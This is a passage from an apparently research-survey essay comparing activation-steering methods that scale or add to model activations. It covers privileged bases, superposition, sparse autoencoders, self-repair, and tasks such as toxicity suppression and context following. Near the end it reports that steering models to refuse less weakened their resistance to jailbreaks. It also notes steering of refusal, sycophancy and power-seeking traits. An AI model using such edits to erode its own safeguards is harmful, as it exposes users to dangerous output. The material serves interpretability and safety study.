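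The gate switches abruptly, which is a weakness. A value of 1.01 becomes −0.99, while 0.99 stays unchanged, so a tiny difference between two texts can become a large one after the edit. Scaling, by contrast, changes nearby values by nearly the same amount. Using the posterior probability to set the strength of the edit, much as DSAS does for a whole token, would smooth the jump.

Gating can also be combined with scaling. Haider and colleagues found that weakening coordinates at all values raised Llama's perplexity by 2.9 to 3.7, while weakening them only within the range typical of a concept raised it by 0.5 to 0.8. Whether to use a gate is therefore a separate choice from whether to multiply or add, and a gated method can outperform another without its operation being better.

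### A fair test against SADI and AUSteer

Fereidouni and colleagues did not compare GAPS with SADI or AUSteer. We cannot tell from the published results which is better, because they come from different models and activations, and mostly from different tasks. GAPS edits hidden states, which are the activations on which SADI performs worst, while AUSteer edits the outputs of attention heads or feed-forward blocks.

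A direct comparison would need four versions of one method: adding and scaling, each with a fixed mask and with a live gate. All four should use the same examples, the same candidate coordinates and either the same token gate or none. Running them on both hidden states and head outputs would keep the choice of location from favouring one operation. The scaling versions would also need a separate factor for each coordinate, chosen to move that coordinate from its unwanted average towards its wanted one.

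Each version should have the same number of settings to tune, the same capability budget, and a limit on how much fluency the steered text can lose. The test should include both toxicity tasks and multiple-choice questions. A toxic prompt already contains the behaviour that a live gate has to detect. On a yes-or-no question, the unwanted behaviour is a wrong answer that the model has not yet written, so the gate may have little to detect.

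## Whether single heads and coordinates are the right units

Scaling a single coordinate makes sense only if the axes along which a model stores its activations matter for its behaviour. Adding a vector requires no such assumption. Suppose we rotate an activation $h$ with a matrix $R$ and undo the rotation in the next weight matrix $W$:

$$(W R^{-1})(R h) = W h .$$

Suppose we rotate a model's activations $h$ by a matrix $R$ and undo the rotation before the next step, so that step receives the same numbers as before. A steering vector $v$ carries over to the new axes, because adding $Rv$ to $Rh$ gives $R(h+v)$. But scaling one coordinate has a different effect after the rotation. Doubling the first coordinate of (2, 0) gives (4, 0), but if we rotate (2, 0) by 45 degrees, double the first coordinate and rotate back, we get (3, −1). If nothing in the model singles out one set of axes, the choice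 of which edits count as "scaling one coordinate" is arbitrary.

### Which activations have fixed axes

Neurons have fixed axes because the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately. ReLU, for example, turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). If we rotate (1, −1) counterclockwise by 45 degrees, apply ReLU and rotate back, we get (1, −1) again. Rotating the axes therefore changes what the model computes. Researchers call such axes a privileged basis.

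The architecture does not fix any axes for the hidden state. After RMSNorm, each block multiplies the hidden state by a full matrix, which can absorb a rotation. RMSNorm itself rescales the hidden state based only on its length, which a rotation preserves, and one can move the learned gains into the next matrix. The outputs of feed-forward blocks have no fixed axes either. The same is true of the 128 coordinates of a head's output, since the head only averages value vectors before a matrix expands the result. However, each head has its own attention weights, so one cannot mix the outputs of two heads without changing the model.

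The architecture thus gives a reason to treat neurons and whole heads as units, as two of SADI's three variants do, but no reason to treat the coordinates that AUSteer and GAPS edit that way.

The experiments in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* support this distinction for feed-forward blocks. They searched Llama 3.1 8B for circuits, small sets of units that are enough to produce a behaviour, in this case choosing between verb forms such as "is" and "are". The measure of success is

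$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)},$$

where $m$ is the logit of the right verb minus that of the wrong one. It is measured in the full model $M$, with all units outside the circuit set to their averages ($C$), and with every unit set to its average ($\varnothing$). For similar faithfulness, circuits made of neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of coordinates of the blocks' outputs.

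### Outlier coordinates in the hidden state

Training can favour certain axes even where the architecture does not. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, examined a model with 200 million weights and hidden states of 1,280 coordinates. In a typical layer, 20 to 60 coordinates sometimes exceeded 6 in absolute value, far above the rest. They also calculated the kurtosis of each hidden state, which measures how often extreme values occur:

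$$\frac{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (h_i - \bar h)^4}{\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (h_i - \bar h)^2\right)^2} .$$

The coordinates of the hidden states had a kurtosis far above 3, the value for a normal distribution. If concepts pointed in directions unrelated to the axes, the coordinates should look like draws from that distribution. After a random rotation of the same hidden states, the kurtosis was almost exactly 3, so the extreme values line up with the model's axes.

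Elhage and colleagues then looked for the cause of the outliers, which remained when they replaced the normalisation with one that treats all axes alike. Rotating a finished model's weights hardly changed its predictions, which is evidence against rounding errors as the cause. Models trained with random rotations between the hidden state and the blocks performed as well as ordinary ones, and their hidden states had a kurtosis of almost exactly 3, so a model does not need outliers there to work well. The main remaining candidate was Adam, the usual training algorithm, which rescales the update to each weight separately. A follow-up post, *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, supports this explanation with a model of 12 million weights, which had no preferred axes when trained with plain stochastic gradient descent instead of Adam.

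A side effect of training can still matter in the finished model. Roh and colleagues set single hidden-state coordinates to zero in every layer and measured accuracy on MMLU. On average over the 57 subjects, zeroing the most damaging coordinate lowered accuracy by 14.6 percentage points in Gemma-2-2B and 51.3 points in Qwen3-8B. Zeroing the hundredth most damaging lowered it by only 2.3 and 1.3 points.

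These losses do not show that the coordinates hold knowledge of a subject. Qwen3-8B fell to 22%, below the 25% expected from guessing, which suggests general damage. Normalisation could cause part of this damage. If one coordinate holds half of a hidden state's squared length, setting it to zero makes every other coordinate 41% larger after RMSNorm. The losses are also somewhat inflated, because the same 50 questions were used to pick each subject's worst coordinate and to measure the loss.

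Some of these coordinates do vary with the content of the text. In Gemma, coordinate 334 was high on words that name the topic, such as "biology" and "mathematics". Coordinate 1046 was high on numbers and symbols in maths questions, and coordinate 2106 on terms such as "ATP" and "phosphorylation" in biology questions. Of the 100 tokens with the highest values of coordinate 2106 in biology questions, 73% were biological terms. In maths questions, 54% of its top tokens were general words. A random coordinate would also have many biological terms among its top tokens in a biology exam, so the 73% needs a baseline. Roh and colleagues acknowledge that a coordinate can serve several concepts.

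### Superposition

Language models represent far more concepts than a hidden state has coordinates. The superposition hypothesis explains this by supposing that concepts correspond to directions that overlap slightly, so that many more fit in the same space. Each concept is then spread over many coordinates, which it shares with other concepts.

A short calculation shows what this would do to element-wise scaling. Let $d$ be the direction of the wanted concept and $c$ that of another concept, both of length 1. If the activation is $d$ and we multiply coordinate $i$ by $1+\delta$, then

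$$\text{change along } d = \delta\, d_i^2, \qquad \text{change along } c = \delta\, d_i c_i .$$

Suppose the unit vector $d$ is a concept's direction in the activation. If the concept lies along axis $i$, then $d_i = 1$, and multiplying coordinate $i$ by 1.5 makes the concept 50% stronger. If the concept is spread evenly over 4,096 coordinates, the same edit makes it only 0.012% stronger. Every other evenly spread concept changes by the same amount, up or down, so the side effects are as large as the intended effect. Scaling more coordinates does not solve this, because scaling all of them strengthens the whole activation. A steering vector along $d$ avoids the problem because it changes another concept only to the extent that their directions overlap.

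Real neurons lie somewhere between these extremes. In the verb experiments, about 200 of the 458,752 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B gave almost perfect faithfulness. So the behaviour is spread over many neurons, but they are a tiny share of the total.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, found a more concentrated case. They asked four models whether simple factual statements were true or false, and paired each statement with one of the opposite truth value. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, replacing a single neuron's value with its value on the partner statement removed 53% of the right answer's lead over the wrong one. In Gemma, Qwen and Mistral models, replacing the values of two neurons removed 54% to 57%. The Llama neuron's output weights promote "true" and "yes" and suppress "false", so it may affect which answer word the model produces but not how the model judges the statement.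 The experiment covers one task, and only statements the models classified correctly.

### Learned features as an alternative

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to undo superposition by learning a new and much larger set of axes. It is a small network that approximates an activation $x$ as a sum of a few directions from a long list:

$$\hat x = b + \sum_f z_f\, d_f .$$

The directions $d_f$ are fixed after training, and the feature values $z_f$ are calculated from $x$. Training minimises the reconstruction error $\|x - \hat x\|^2$ plus a penalty on the number of nonzero features. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) uses SAEs for Gemma-2-9B in which about 10 of 131,000 features are nonzero for a typical token.

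To steer, they set one feature to a chosen value $\alpha$, rebuild the activation and add back the part that the SAE failed to reconstruct. Everything else cancels, which leaves

$$x' = x + (\alpha - z_f)\, d_f .$$

Multiplying the feature by $k$ instead gives $x' = x + (k-1)\,z_f\, d_f$. This is element-wise scaling along a learned axis. Zero has a clear meaning here, since $z_f = 0$ when the SAE does not detect the feature.

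Features can still work poorly for steering. In Chalnev, Siu and Conmy (2024), *Improving Steering Vectors by Targeting Sparse Autoencoder Features*, one feature was active on months that follow a day, as in "1st of January", but adding its direction made the model write years. A feature, like a single coordinate, can therefore detect one thing in the input and promote another in the output. Over nine topics, adding the direction of a matching feature scored 0.13 on a combined measure of topic and coherence, while adding a difference of means scored 0.22. A vector designed to raise the target feature in the model's subsequent text scored 0.36.

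AxBench, a 2025 steering benchmark, likewise found SAEs weaker than simple baselines. Jørgensen and Hansen argue that much of this weakness came from how features were chosen and labelled. They matched features to the tags that users give their posts on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, and tuned the strength for each feature. On several of the sites, the results came close to AxBench's score for LoRA fine-tuning, though prompting remained better. Prompting also scored higher on their labels than on the original ones, so their topics were probably easier, which makes the comparison with the older LoRA score less certain.

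Comparisons of SAE features with the model's own units do not clearly favour SAEs. In the verb experiments, circuits made of neurons were as small as circuits made of SAE features once the influence of each unit was estimated with a better method. Using neurons also avoids the reconstruction error that SAEs introduce. However, Jørgensen and Hansen cite a 2025 study in which SAE features were more specific to one concept than neurons were.

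*MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, tests whether a set of units represents a particular step of a calculation. To solve "17 + 25", for example, the model must carry a one. The test replaces the values of the units thought to represent this step with their values from "30 + 47", where nothing is carried. If these are the right units, the answer changes from 42 to 32. Directions trained specifically for each step did best, while SAE features did no better than plain coordinates of the activations. This suggests that the coordinates are not ideal units, but that an SAE does not automatically find better ones.

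None of these studies ran SADI or AUSteer, so we do not know whether scaling SAE features would steer better than either.

### Random heads can steer as well as selected ones

Many papers cite successful steering as evidence of where a behaviour is located. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, tested this inference on truthfulness in Alpaca-7B, using ITI's setup. They selected the 16 of 1,024 heads whose probes best separated true from false answers, and compared them with 16 randomly chosen heads, repeating the random choice 16 times.

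With ITI's own shifts, steering the selected heads gave a much higher combined score for truthfulness and informativeness than steering random heads ($p = 1.6 \times 10^{-8}$). Steering random heads often had no visible effect. By the usual standard, this would be strong evidence that truthfulness is located in the selected heads.

They then replaced ITI's shifts with trained ones. For each question, let $y^+$ be a truthful answer and $y^-$ an untruthful one, with probabilities $\pi$ after the edit and $\pi_0$ before it. The training objective, known as IPO, is to minimise

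$$\sum_j \left[\log\frac{\pi(y_j^+)}{\pi_0(y_j^+)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_j^-)}{\pi_0(y_j^-)} - \frac{1}{2\tau}\right]^2 .$$

This raises the truthful answer relative to the untruthful one until the gain reaches a target set by $\tau$. The edit at each layer has the form

$$h' = h + (a \cdot o)\sum_{k \in S} W_k\, b_k ,$$

where $o$ holds the joined outputs of all the layer's heads, $W_k$ is the output matrix of head $k$, and $S$ is the set of chosen heads. Training finds the vectors $a$ and $b_k$. The edit adds a fixed direction with a strength that varies with the text.

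With trained edits, the 16 selected heads did about as well as an edit through all 1,024 heads, but so did many of the random sets that had looked useless with ITI's shifts. Wang and Veitch also trained edits for 24 randomly chosen single heads. Five of these heads were as effective as the edit through all heads, and none of the five had an accurate probe.

The single-head result helps explain the result for random sets of 16 heads. If about one head in five is enough by itself, a random set of 16 contains at least one such head about 98% of the time. Location still matters somewhat, since 19 of the 24 heads did not reach the same level by themselves.

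Edits at random heads may also have worked partly because they used information from other heads. Wang and Veitch restrict the vectors $b_k$ to the chosen heads but not the vector $a$, so the strength of the edit can depend on every head in the layer, including heads with accurate probes. Testing a constant strength would show how much this matters. In LoFiT, however, constant trained shifts also worked well at random heads on two of three tasks.

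### Why random choice still hurts scaling

Random selection clearly hurt SADI and AUSteer. This is consistent with Wang and Veitch, because the edits differ in how much they depend on the head's own output.

As LoFiT's results suggested, adding a trained shift can work even through a head whose own output is irrelevant to the task, but scaling that output cannot. ITI's shifts can also add something new, but they take their direction from the head's activations. Wang and Veitch point out that this direction may be mostly noise in a head that barely separates true from false answers.

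The kind of test may matter too. The selected heads kept a small advantage on multiple-choice questions even when the edits were trained, and most of the evidence for selection in SADI and AUSteer comes from such questions. Settling this for scaling would require training only the scaling factors, on selected and on random heads, and testing both kinds of answer.

Kadir and Sonntag (2026), in *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, report a similar result for a model that also processes images. They ranked heads by 12 measures of attention to the relevant part of an image and took the top 100 from each ranking. Then they forced the heads in each set to attend to one of four pictures. The steering score was the probability of the correct answer with attention on the right picture, minus its probability with attention on a wrong one. None of the 12 sets scored significantly better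 than random heads from the same layers. Scores for individual random sets ranged from −0.34 to +0.84, so comparing a method with only one random set provides very little evidence.

Blocking the heads' attention to the image gave a different result. Two of the 12 sets mattered more than all 250 random sets. Those heads seem necessary, even though many others could steer the model. This experiment changes attention weights rather than scaling outputs, but it shows why a claim about location needs a test of necessity. Wang and Veitch likewise write that the strongest standard would be to show that a location is unique or at least necessary.

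### Compensation by later layers

Tests of necessity have their own difficulty, because later layers can make up for a missing component. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) describes this for whole attention layers. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured it for single heads by comparing two changes:

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{direct effect} .$$

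A head's direct effect is what the head itself adds to the correct token's logit. If a head adds 0.5 and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the rest of the model has made up for 0.3. Such repair has been found in several families of models. It was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token, sometimes exceeding the head's original contribution. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) reports that one backup head's contribution in GPT-2 small rose from 0.07 to 0.21 after the main heads for the task were removed.

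Perhaps 30% of the repair comes from the final normalisation, according to Rushing and Nanda. If $S$ and $S'$ are the normalisation factors before and after the edit, and only the head's direct effect changes, then

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{direct effect} .$$

Removing a head tends to shorten the hidden state, so normalisation scales up everything that remains. The formula also applies when a method amplifies a head. Suppose the original logit is 10, the head's direct effect rises by 0.5, and the final hidden state becomes 2% longer. The logit then rises by only 0.29. Scaling up a head can therefore have less effect than its contribution suggests, even if no later block changes its output.

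Ahmad and colleagues offer a simpler account of how later blocks respond. They gradually moved the neurons behind the true-or-false answer from their normal values ($\lambda = 1$) to their values on the partner statement ($\lambda = -1$). For each later unit, such as a neuron, they measured its contribution $E$ to the right answer's lead and fitted a line:

$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda .$$

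Of the 81 later units that the edit could reach, 68 had a reliable slope. The slope was negative in 52 of them, meaning that those units counteract the edited neurons. Weakening the edited neurons also weakens this counteraction, which looks like repair. On this account, the counteraction is already present in the unedited model and is not a reaction to damage.

Ahmad and colleagues did not test amplification, but if the line continued above $\lambda = 1$, strengthening a useful neuron would also strengthen the units that oppose it, and part of the gain would be lost. The responses levelled off beyond $\lambda = -1$, which suggests the line would not hold for factors as large as AUSteer's.

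Something similar happens to the hidden state as a whole. In *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) inserted artificial activations into several models. The more layers these passed through, the more their changes in length resembled those of natural activations. The researchers conclude that later layers pull unusual activations back towards basins, the regions that ordinary text produces. They argue that steering works when it moves an activation from one basin to another, for example from complying to refusing. In Llama 3 8B Instruct, moving the activation at a single token was enough to make the model refuse a harmless request.

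If this is right, scaling a relevant coordinate by a small factor may have almost no effect until the activation crosses a boundary. Testing each coordinate at one modest strength would then miss some that matter.

Some compensation appears only in the finished text. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) describes models that stop partway through a steered answer, write that they will start again, and return to the original question. Disabling a set of SAE features associated with this self-correction made it 25% less frequent. The experiments only added vectors to the hidden state at one layer, so it is unknown whether scaling heads or neurons causes the same behavior.

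## What each method can and cannot change in the output

The choice between multiplying and adding depends partly on the change wanted. Multiplying an activation has no effect if it is zero, while adding a constant vector shifts the activations in the same direction for every text.

### Favouring the prompt over memory

Suppose a prompt states that the capital of Poland is London and then asks for the capital of Poland. The model has two candidate answers, London from the prompt and Warsaw from its training. Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023), in *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, built 62,992 such prompts by pairing countries with the wrong capitals. They then looked for single attention heads in Pythia-1.4B that favour one answer or the other. If $u_y$ is the row of the vocabulary matrix for token $y$, a head's direct contribution to Warsaw's lead is

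$$(u_{\text{Warsaw}} - u_{\text{London}})\cdot \text{head}_k ,$$

leaving aside the final normalisation. Among the model's 384 heads, head 7 in layer 15 most usefully promoted the remembered city. Trials on 200 examples gave −0.7 as the best factor for it.

Without the edit, the model gave the city from the prompt 26% of the time and the remembered city 43% of the time. With the factor of −0.7, these figures became 86.2% and 4%. Because the factor is negative, the head now reduces the remembered city's lead instead of increasing it. If the head normally adds 2 to the lead of Warsaw (the remembered city) over London (the city in the prompt), and the rest of the model puts London ahead by 1, Warsaw wins by 1. Switching the head off makes London win by 1, and a factor of −0.7 makes it win by 2.4.

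Scaling suits this task because the head's output depends on the question. The head promotes Warsaw for Poland and Paris for France, so scaling its output by the same factor makes the correct capital less likely in each case. A constant vector added at the same place could make the names of capitals less likely in general, but that would include London.

The opposite change was much harder to produce. Amplifying the same head raised the share of remembered answers only from 43% to 50%. Yu, Merullo and Pavlick suggest that attention alone may not be enough, since earlier work places much factual knowledge in the feed-forward blocks.

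The edit also failed outside geography. On CounterFact, which covers facts such as which company makes a product, scaling the same head by the same factor reduced both answers from memory and answers from the prompt, and produced more invalid answers. An analysis of the head's weights showed that it mainly promotes geographical words, so it is not a general switch between memory and prompt.

Later work attempted the general version by adding vectors. *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (Goyal and Daumé, 2026) compared five methods on questions paired with a passage that contradicts what the model learned. Each method acts at one layer and one token position. Four add a vector: a difference of means, the weights of a probe, or one of two kinds of trained vector. The fifth removes a direction from the activation.

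They also ran tests with no passage and with a distractor, a passage on a related topic that doesn't answer the question. For a question about the 1994 college basketball champions, the distractor names the 1996 winner. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, with the range over the five methods after the arrow. "Correct" means the passage's answer in the first column and the original answer in the other two.

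| Model | Contradicting passage | No passage | Distractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 35 → 52–57 | 49 → 43–52 | 46 → 21–25 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 55 → 76–82 | 42 → 39–47 | 25 → 1–8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 52 → 60–67 | 32 → 25–32 | 22 → 4–8 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 55 → 63–69 | 18 → 14–20 | 14 → 1–4 |

Every method made the models follow the passage more often, and most barely changed the answers the models gave without a passage. But the steered models also followed passages they should have ignored. Even with the best method, Qwen lost two-thirds of its correct answers in the distractor test.

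The steering vectors worked on varied questions, where the scaled head would probably have failed, but their gains were smaller than the head's 60-point gain on capitals. The tasks are too different to rank the two methods. Yu, Merullo and Pavlick did not test distractors. A head scaled by a negative factor might do badly on them, because it makes the remembered answer less likely even when the prompt offers no good alternative.

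### Using the middle of a long prompt

Language models have tended to overlook information in the middle of a long prompt. In *Mitigate Position Bias in LLMs via Scaling a Single Hidden States Channel*, Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) traced part of this bias to hidden-state coordinates that rise or fall steadily with a token's position. They found these coordinates by averaging hidden states over 2,000 random strings, which removes most of the effect of the strings' content.

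Suppose such a coordinate is roughly $a + bp$ at position $p$. For two tokens at positions $p_1$ and $p_2$, the difference is $b(p_1 - p_2)$. Multiplying the coordinate by $s$ changes the difference to

$$s\,b\,(p_1 - p_2),$$

so a factor of 0.5 halves it, 0 removes it and −1 reverses it. Adding the same number at every token leaves the difference as it was. Scaling therefore suits this correction, and it needs no knowledge of where the important passage is.

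An addition can help if the user already knows which item is relevant, though such a user hardly needs the method. In Mistral-7B, subtracting a fixed value from one coordinate, only at the tokens of the wanted item, greatly increased the attention to that item.

Yu, Jiang and colleagues kept the ten smoothest candidate coordinates, scaled each in turn, and chose the one with the lowest error on 100 retrieval examples. They tried factors of 0.5, 0, −0.5 and −1. Scaling the coordinate in every layer or every module made the models unstable, so they limited the edit to the middle layers and to the attention weights of the last token:

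$$\bar q = W^Q f(h_{\text{last}}), \qquad \bar k_j = W^K f(h_j),$$

where $f$ scales the chosen coordinate and the usual position encoding follows. The hidden states in the running sum stay unchanged. This avoids the compounding that may have damaged SADI's hidden-state variant.

The table shows accuracy at finding one of 140 key–value pairs, averaged over five positions in the prompt. Ms-PoE, an alternative method, rescales each head's position encoding.

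| Model | Unedited | One coordinate scaled | Ms-PoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 55.6 | 63.8 | 57.6 |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 71.0 | 53.9 | 56.7 |
| Vicuna-7B | 20.0 | 31.1 | 32.3 |
| Vicuna-13B | 62.2 | 73.1 | 69.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 94.2 | 94.2 | 95.0 |
| Gemma-1.1-7B | 82.3 | 97.5 | 0.0 |
| Qwen1.5-7B | 79.6 | 92.5 | 2.2 |
| MPT-30B | 50.7 | 65.9 | – |

Six of the eight models improved, some by a lot, but LLaMA-2-13B lost 17 points even though the search for settings used the same kind of task. Some of the gain was offset by lower accuracy at the start of the prompt. In LLaMA-2-7B, accuracy rose from 78.0% to 94.6% when the pair was at the end and fell from 77.6% to 63.6% when it was at the beginning.

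On questions that require reading 20 documents, the largest average gain was 9.3 points. On LongBench, a broader set of long-text tasks, average scores rose by 0 to 1.3 points. MMLU scores hardly changed in the three models tested, but its questions are short, so a coordinate that tracks position over thousands of tokens may matter little there.

This is one of the clearest cases for scaling a single coordinate, but it is now mostly of historical interest. Yu, Jiang and colleagues note that newer models such as Qwen2.5 score almost perfectly on such retrieval tasks, which leaves little bias to correct.

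### Suppressing toxic text

AURA, the dampening method that served as a baseline for activation transport, weakens every neuron that tends to be higher on toxic text. *Whispering Experts* (2024) introduced it with a rule that sets each factor from $A_m$, the neuron's AUROC for toxic against non-toxic text:

$$\alpha_m = 1 - 2\left(A_m - \tfrac12\right) = 2\,(1 - A_m) \qquad \text{if } A_m > \tfrac12 .$$

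A neuron with an AUROC of 0.75 gets a factor of 0.5, and a perfect detector gets 0. All other neurons keep their values. The user doesn't have to choose a strength or a number of neurons, which removes the search that SADI and AUSteer require.

However, the rule is not very selective. About half of the neurons unrelated to toxicity will have an AUROC slightly above 0.5 by chance, and AURA weakens those too. The effect on each is small: at an AUROC of 0.52, the activation is multiplied by 0.96. GAPS ignores coordinates this close to chance.

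AURA multiplies the value before the nonlinear function, so one can make the edit permanent by multiplying a row of the weight matrix and its bias. With ReLU, this is equivalent to scaling the neuron's output, but with the smooth function in LLaMA2 it isn't. Halving an input of 4 lowers the output from 3.93 to 1.76, a drop of slightly more than half. Halving an input of −4 moves the output from −0.07 to −0.24, so a neuron that was almost off becomes a little more active. These changes are small, but "dampening" does not describe the edit exactly for every text.

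Multiplying a neuron's activation is well suited to suppression because the neuron is off at zero, so the edit changes almost nothing on texts that do not activate it. The comparison with activation transport showed that adding a shift can remove more toxicity, but it also lowers MMLU scores more.

AURA's successors limit the edit with a gate instead. The gate in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* is trained on unwanted texts and on a control set of neutral texts that steering should leave alone. For toxicity, ordinary safe text can be both the control set and the target. If the target is narrow, such as refusal phrases, the control set has to be broader, or the model may start refusing harmless requests.

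The trained version combines this gate with both operations. If $f$ is the gate's output, $\lambda$ the overall strength, and $\omega_i$ and $\beta_i$ the trained factor and shift for coordinate $i$, the edit is

$$h_i' = \big(1 + \lambda f\,(\omega_i - 1)\big)\,h_i + \lambda f\,\beta_i .$$

When $f$ is zero, the coordinate keeps its value, whatever the factor and shift are.

### Making a model less inclined to go along

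A model that invents an answer to an unanswerable question may be doing so because it tends to give users what they ask for. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, tested whether a few neurons control this tendency. They asked six models each question ten times and kept 1,000 questions that the model always got right and 1,000 that it always got wrong. For each neuron they measured its share of the feed-forward block's output at the tokens of the answer:

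$$\frac{\|n_u w_u\|}{\|\text{FFN}(x)\|} .$$

A classifier with a penalty that pushes most weights to zero then predicted which answers were wrong. Neurons with positive weights became the "H-neurons", less than 0.1% of all neurons. (The published formula labels correct answers as the positive class, but the text says the opposite, so this looks like a misprint.)

Gao and colleagues multiplied these neurons' activations by factors from 0 to 3 and measured four behaviours: accepting a false premise, following a misleading passage, dropping a correct answer when the user objects, and helping with harmful requests. All four generally became more common as the factor rose. The average slope was about 3.0 in the three smaller models and 2.4 in the three larger ones. If these are percentage points per unit of the factor, raising it from 0 to 3 adds about nine points in the smaller models and seven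 in the larger ones.

The curves did not always move in one direction. In Gemma-3-4B, for example, the tendency to give in to objections rose and then fell. Gao and colleagues conclude that simple suppression or amplification is not enough for effective control.

The four behaviours also changed together, which limits how the scaling factor can be used. Following a passage that contradicts the model's memory counts as a fault in these tests but as the goal in Goyal and Daumé's. Weakening the neurons to make a model less gullible may also make it less likely to accept a correction from an up-to-date document.

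Two follow-up studies cast doubt on whether the neurons control factual errors. Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, selected neurons separately for six domains, including law, finance and code, and scaled their activations in three models. Setting the activations to zero changed the rate of wrong answers by only 0.19 percentage points ($p = 0.316$), and tripling them changed it by −0.06 points. The neurons did predict errors, with an AUROC of 0.783 within a domain but 0.563 in other domains.

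*Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (Cavus, Sabu and colleagues, 2026) reports a significant effect in two models with 4 billion weights. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| | Neurons at zero | Unedited | Neurons doubled | Random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, general trivia | 47.2 | 49.6 | 49.0 | 48.2 |
| MedGemma, biomedical questions | 47.7 | 48.6 | 46.7 | 50.4 |

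Cavus and colleagues take this as support for causal control, but their significance test compares zeroing the selected neurons with leaving the model unedited, not with zeroing random neurons. In Gemma, zeroing random neurons lowered accuracy by 1.4 points, compared with 2.4 for the selected ones. In MedGemma, zeroing random neurons raised accuracy by twice as much as zeroing the selected ones lowered it. The selected neurons supposedly cause errors, yet both zeroing and doubling their activations lowered accuracy in both models. These small changes look more like general disturbance than control over truthfulness.

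Correlated neurons may explain why prediction works better than control. In Gemma, 19 of the 22 neurons selected on three datasets had an absolute correlation above 0.7 with at least one unselected neuron. The classifier can work with only one neuron from a correlated group, but the model uses all of them. If ten neurons carry the same signal equally, setting one to zero removes 10% of the signal and tripling one adds 20%.

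The negative results concern accuracy rather than compliance, so they do not directly contradict Gao and colleagues. A neuron could influence whether a model goes along with a false premise without affecting the model's factual knowledge. But a claim about behaviour also needs a comparison with random neurons on the behavioural tests, which neither follow-up provides.

Other evidence shows that scaling can change dispositions. In experiments by Luo and colleagues, SADI changed three behaviours, including power-seeking, about as much as CAA and ITI did. But SADI scaled attention heads, which meant changing many more numbers than scaling the few H-neurons does.

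### Adding a tone or trait

Scaling cannot switch on a trait that is absent, so adding a steering vector is the natural choice when neither the prompt nor the model's usual style activates that trait.

*Persona Vectors* (Chen, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) computes steering vectors for traits such as malice, sycophancy and a tendency to invent facts. Given a short description of a trait, a language model writes pairs of instructions, one asking for the trait and one for its absence, and questions that could bring it out. The experimenters average the activations over the answers given under each kind of instruction and subtract one average from the other. This is a difference of means, but the examples are free text instead of single answer letters.

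Adding a trait's steering vector to the hidden state of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct strengthened the trait in their answers, as rated by an AI judge. Subtracting the vector weakened traits acquired through fine-tuning on bad data, but strong edits also lowered MMLU scores. Adding the vector during fine-tuning worked better than subtracting it afterwards. The vector already supplies the trait, so training pushes the weights towards it less, and the user removes the vector when training ends.

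The evidence for adding traits in this way comes only from steering vectors. A fair test of scaling would use prompts that do not mention the trait, because a question about power or flattery already produces activations that scaling can enlarge. Two of the three persona traits, sycophancy and inventing facts, also overlap with what H-neurons are supposed to control. Both sets of experiments include Llama-3.1-8B, so it would be easy to compare the two edits on the same questions.

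### Changing confidence without changing the ranking

Some edits change the model's confidence without changing the order of its candidate answers. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) studies entropy neurons, which have large output weights but hardly favour any token over another. Their weights point in directions that the vocabulary matrix maps almost to zero. These neurons make the hidden state longer, so the final normalisation shrinks everything else in it.

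Let $r$ be the length of such a neuron's contribution, relative to the rest of the final hidden state, and suppose the two are at right angles. If the vocabulary matrix ignores the neuron completely, multiplying the neuron by $k$ multiplies every logit by

$$\sqrt{\frac{1 + r^2}{1 + k^2 r^2}} .$$

With $r = 0.3$, tripling the neuron multiplies all logits by 0.78. Three tokens with logits of 4, 2 and 0 then go from probabilities of 86.7%, 11.7% and 1.6% to 79.6%, 16.9% and 3.6%, and the first token remains the most likely. Setting the neuron to zero raises the logits by only 4%, so the edit can reduce confidence much more than it can increase it. The sign of $k$ makes no difference.

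Adding a vector along the neuron's output weights can have the same effect as scaling its activation, but the vector acts on every text, including those where the activation is zero. Stolfo and colleagues disabled such neurons to learn how they work and did not compare scaling with adding a vector as steering methods.

An edit that changes the model's confidence but not which answer is most probable cannot improve accuracy when the model always gives its most probable answer. It could help when a program samples from the probabilities or withholds answers below a confidence threshold. Some apparent changes in behaviour may be changes in confidence, because a judge that reads sampled text sees more unusual answers when the probabilities are flatter.

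### Side effects under changed conditions

Steering can weaken a safeguard while fluency and exam scores stay normal. In their second experiment, Goyal and Daumé steered models to stop refusing harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to make a realistic prop knife for a play. They then tested whether the models still handled harmful requests safely, both alone and preceded by a jailbreak, a text meant to get around the model's safety training. The jailbreak test combined 25 such texts with 100 harmful requests.

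The table shows percentages before steering and the range over the five methods afterwards.

| Model | Harmless requests answered | Plain harmful requests handled safely | Harmful requests with a jailbreak handled safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 84 → 88–94 | 97 → 87–98 | 55 → 25–36 |
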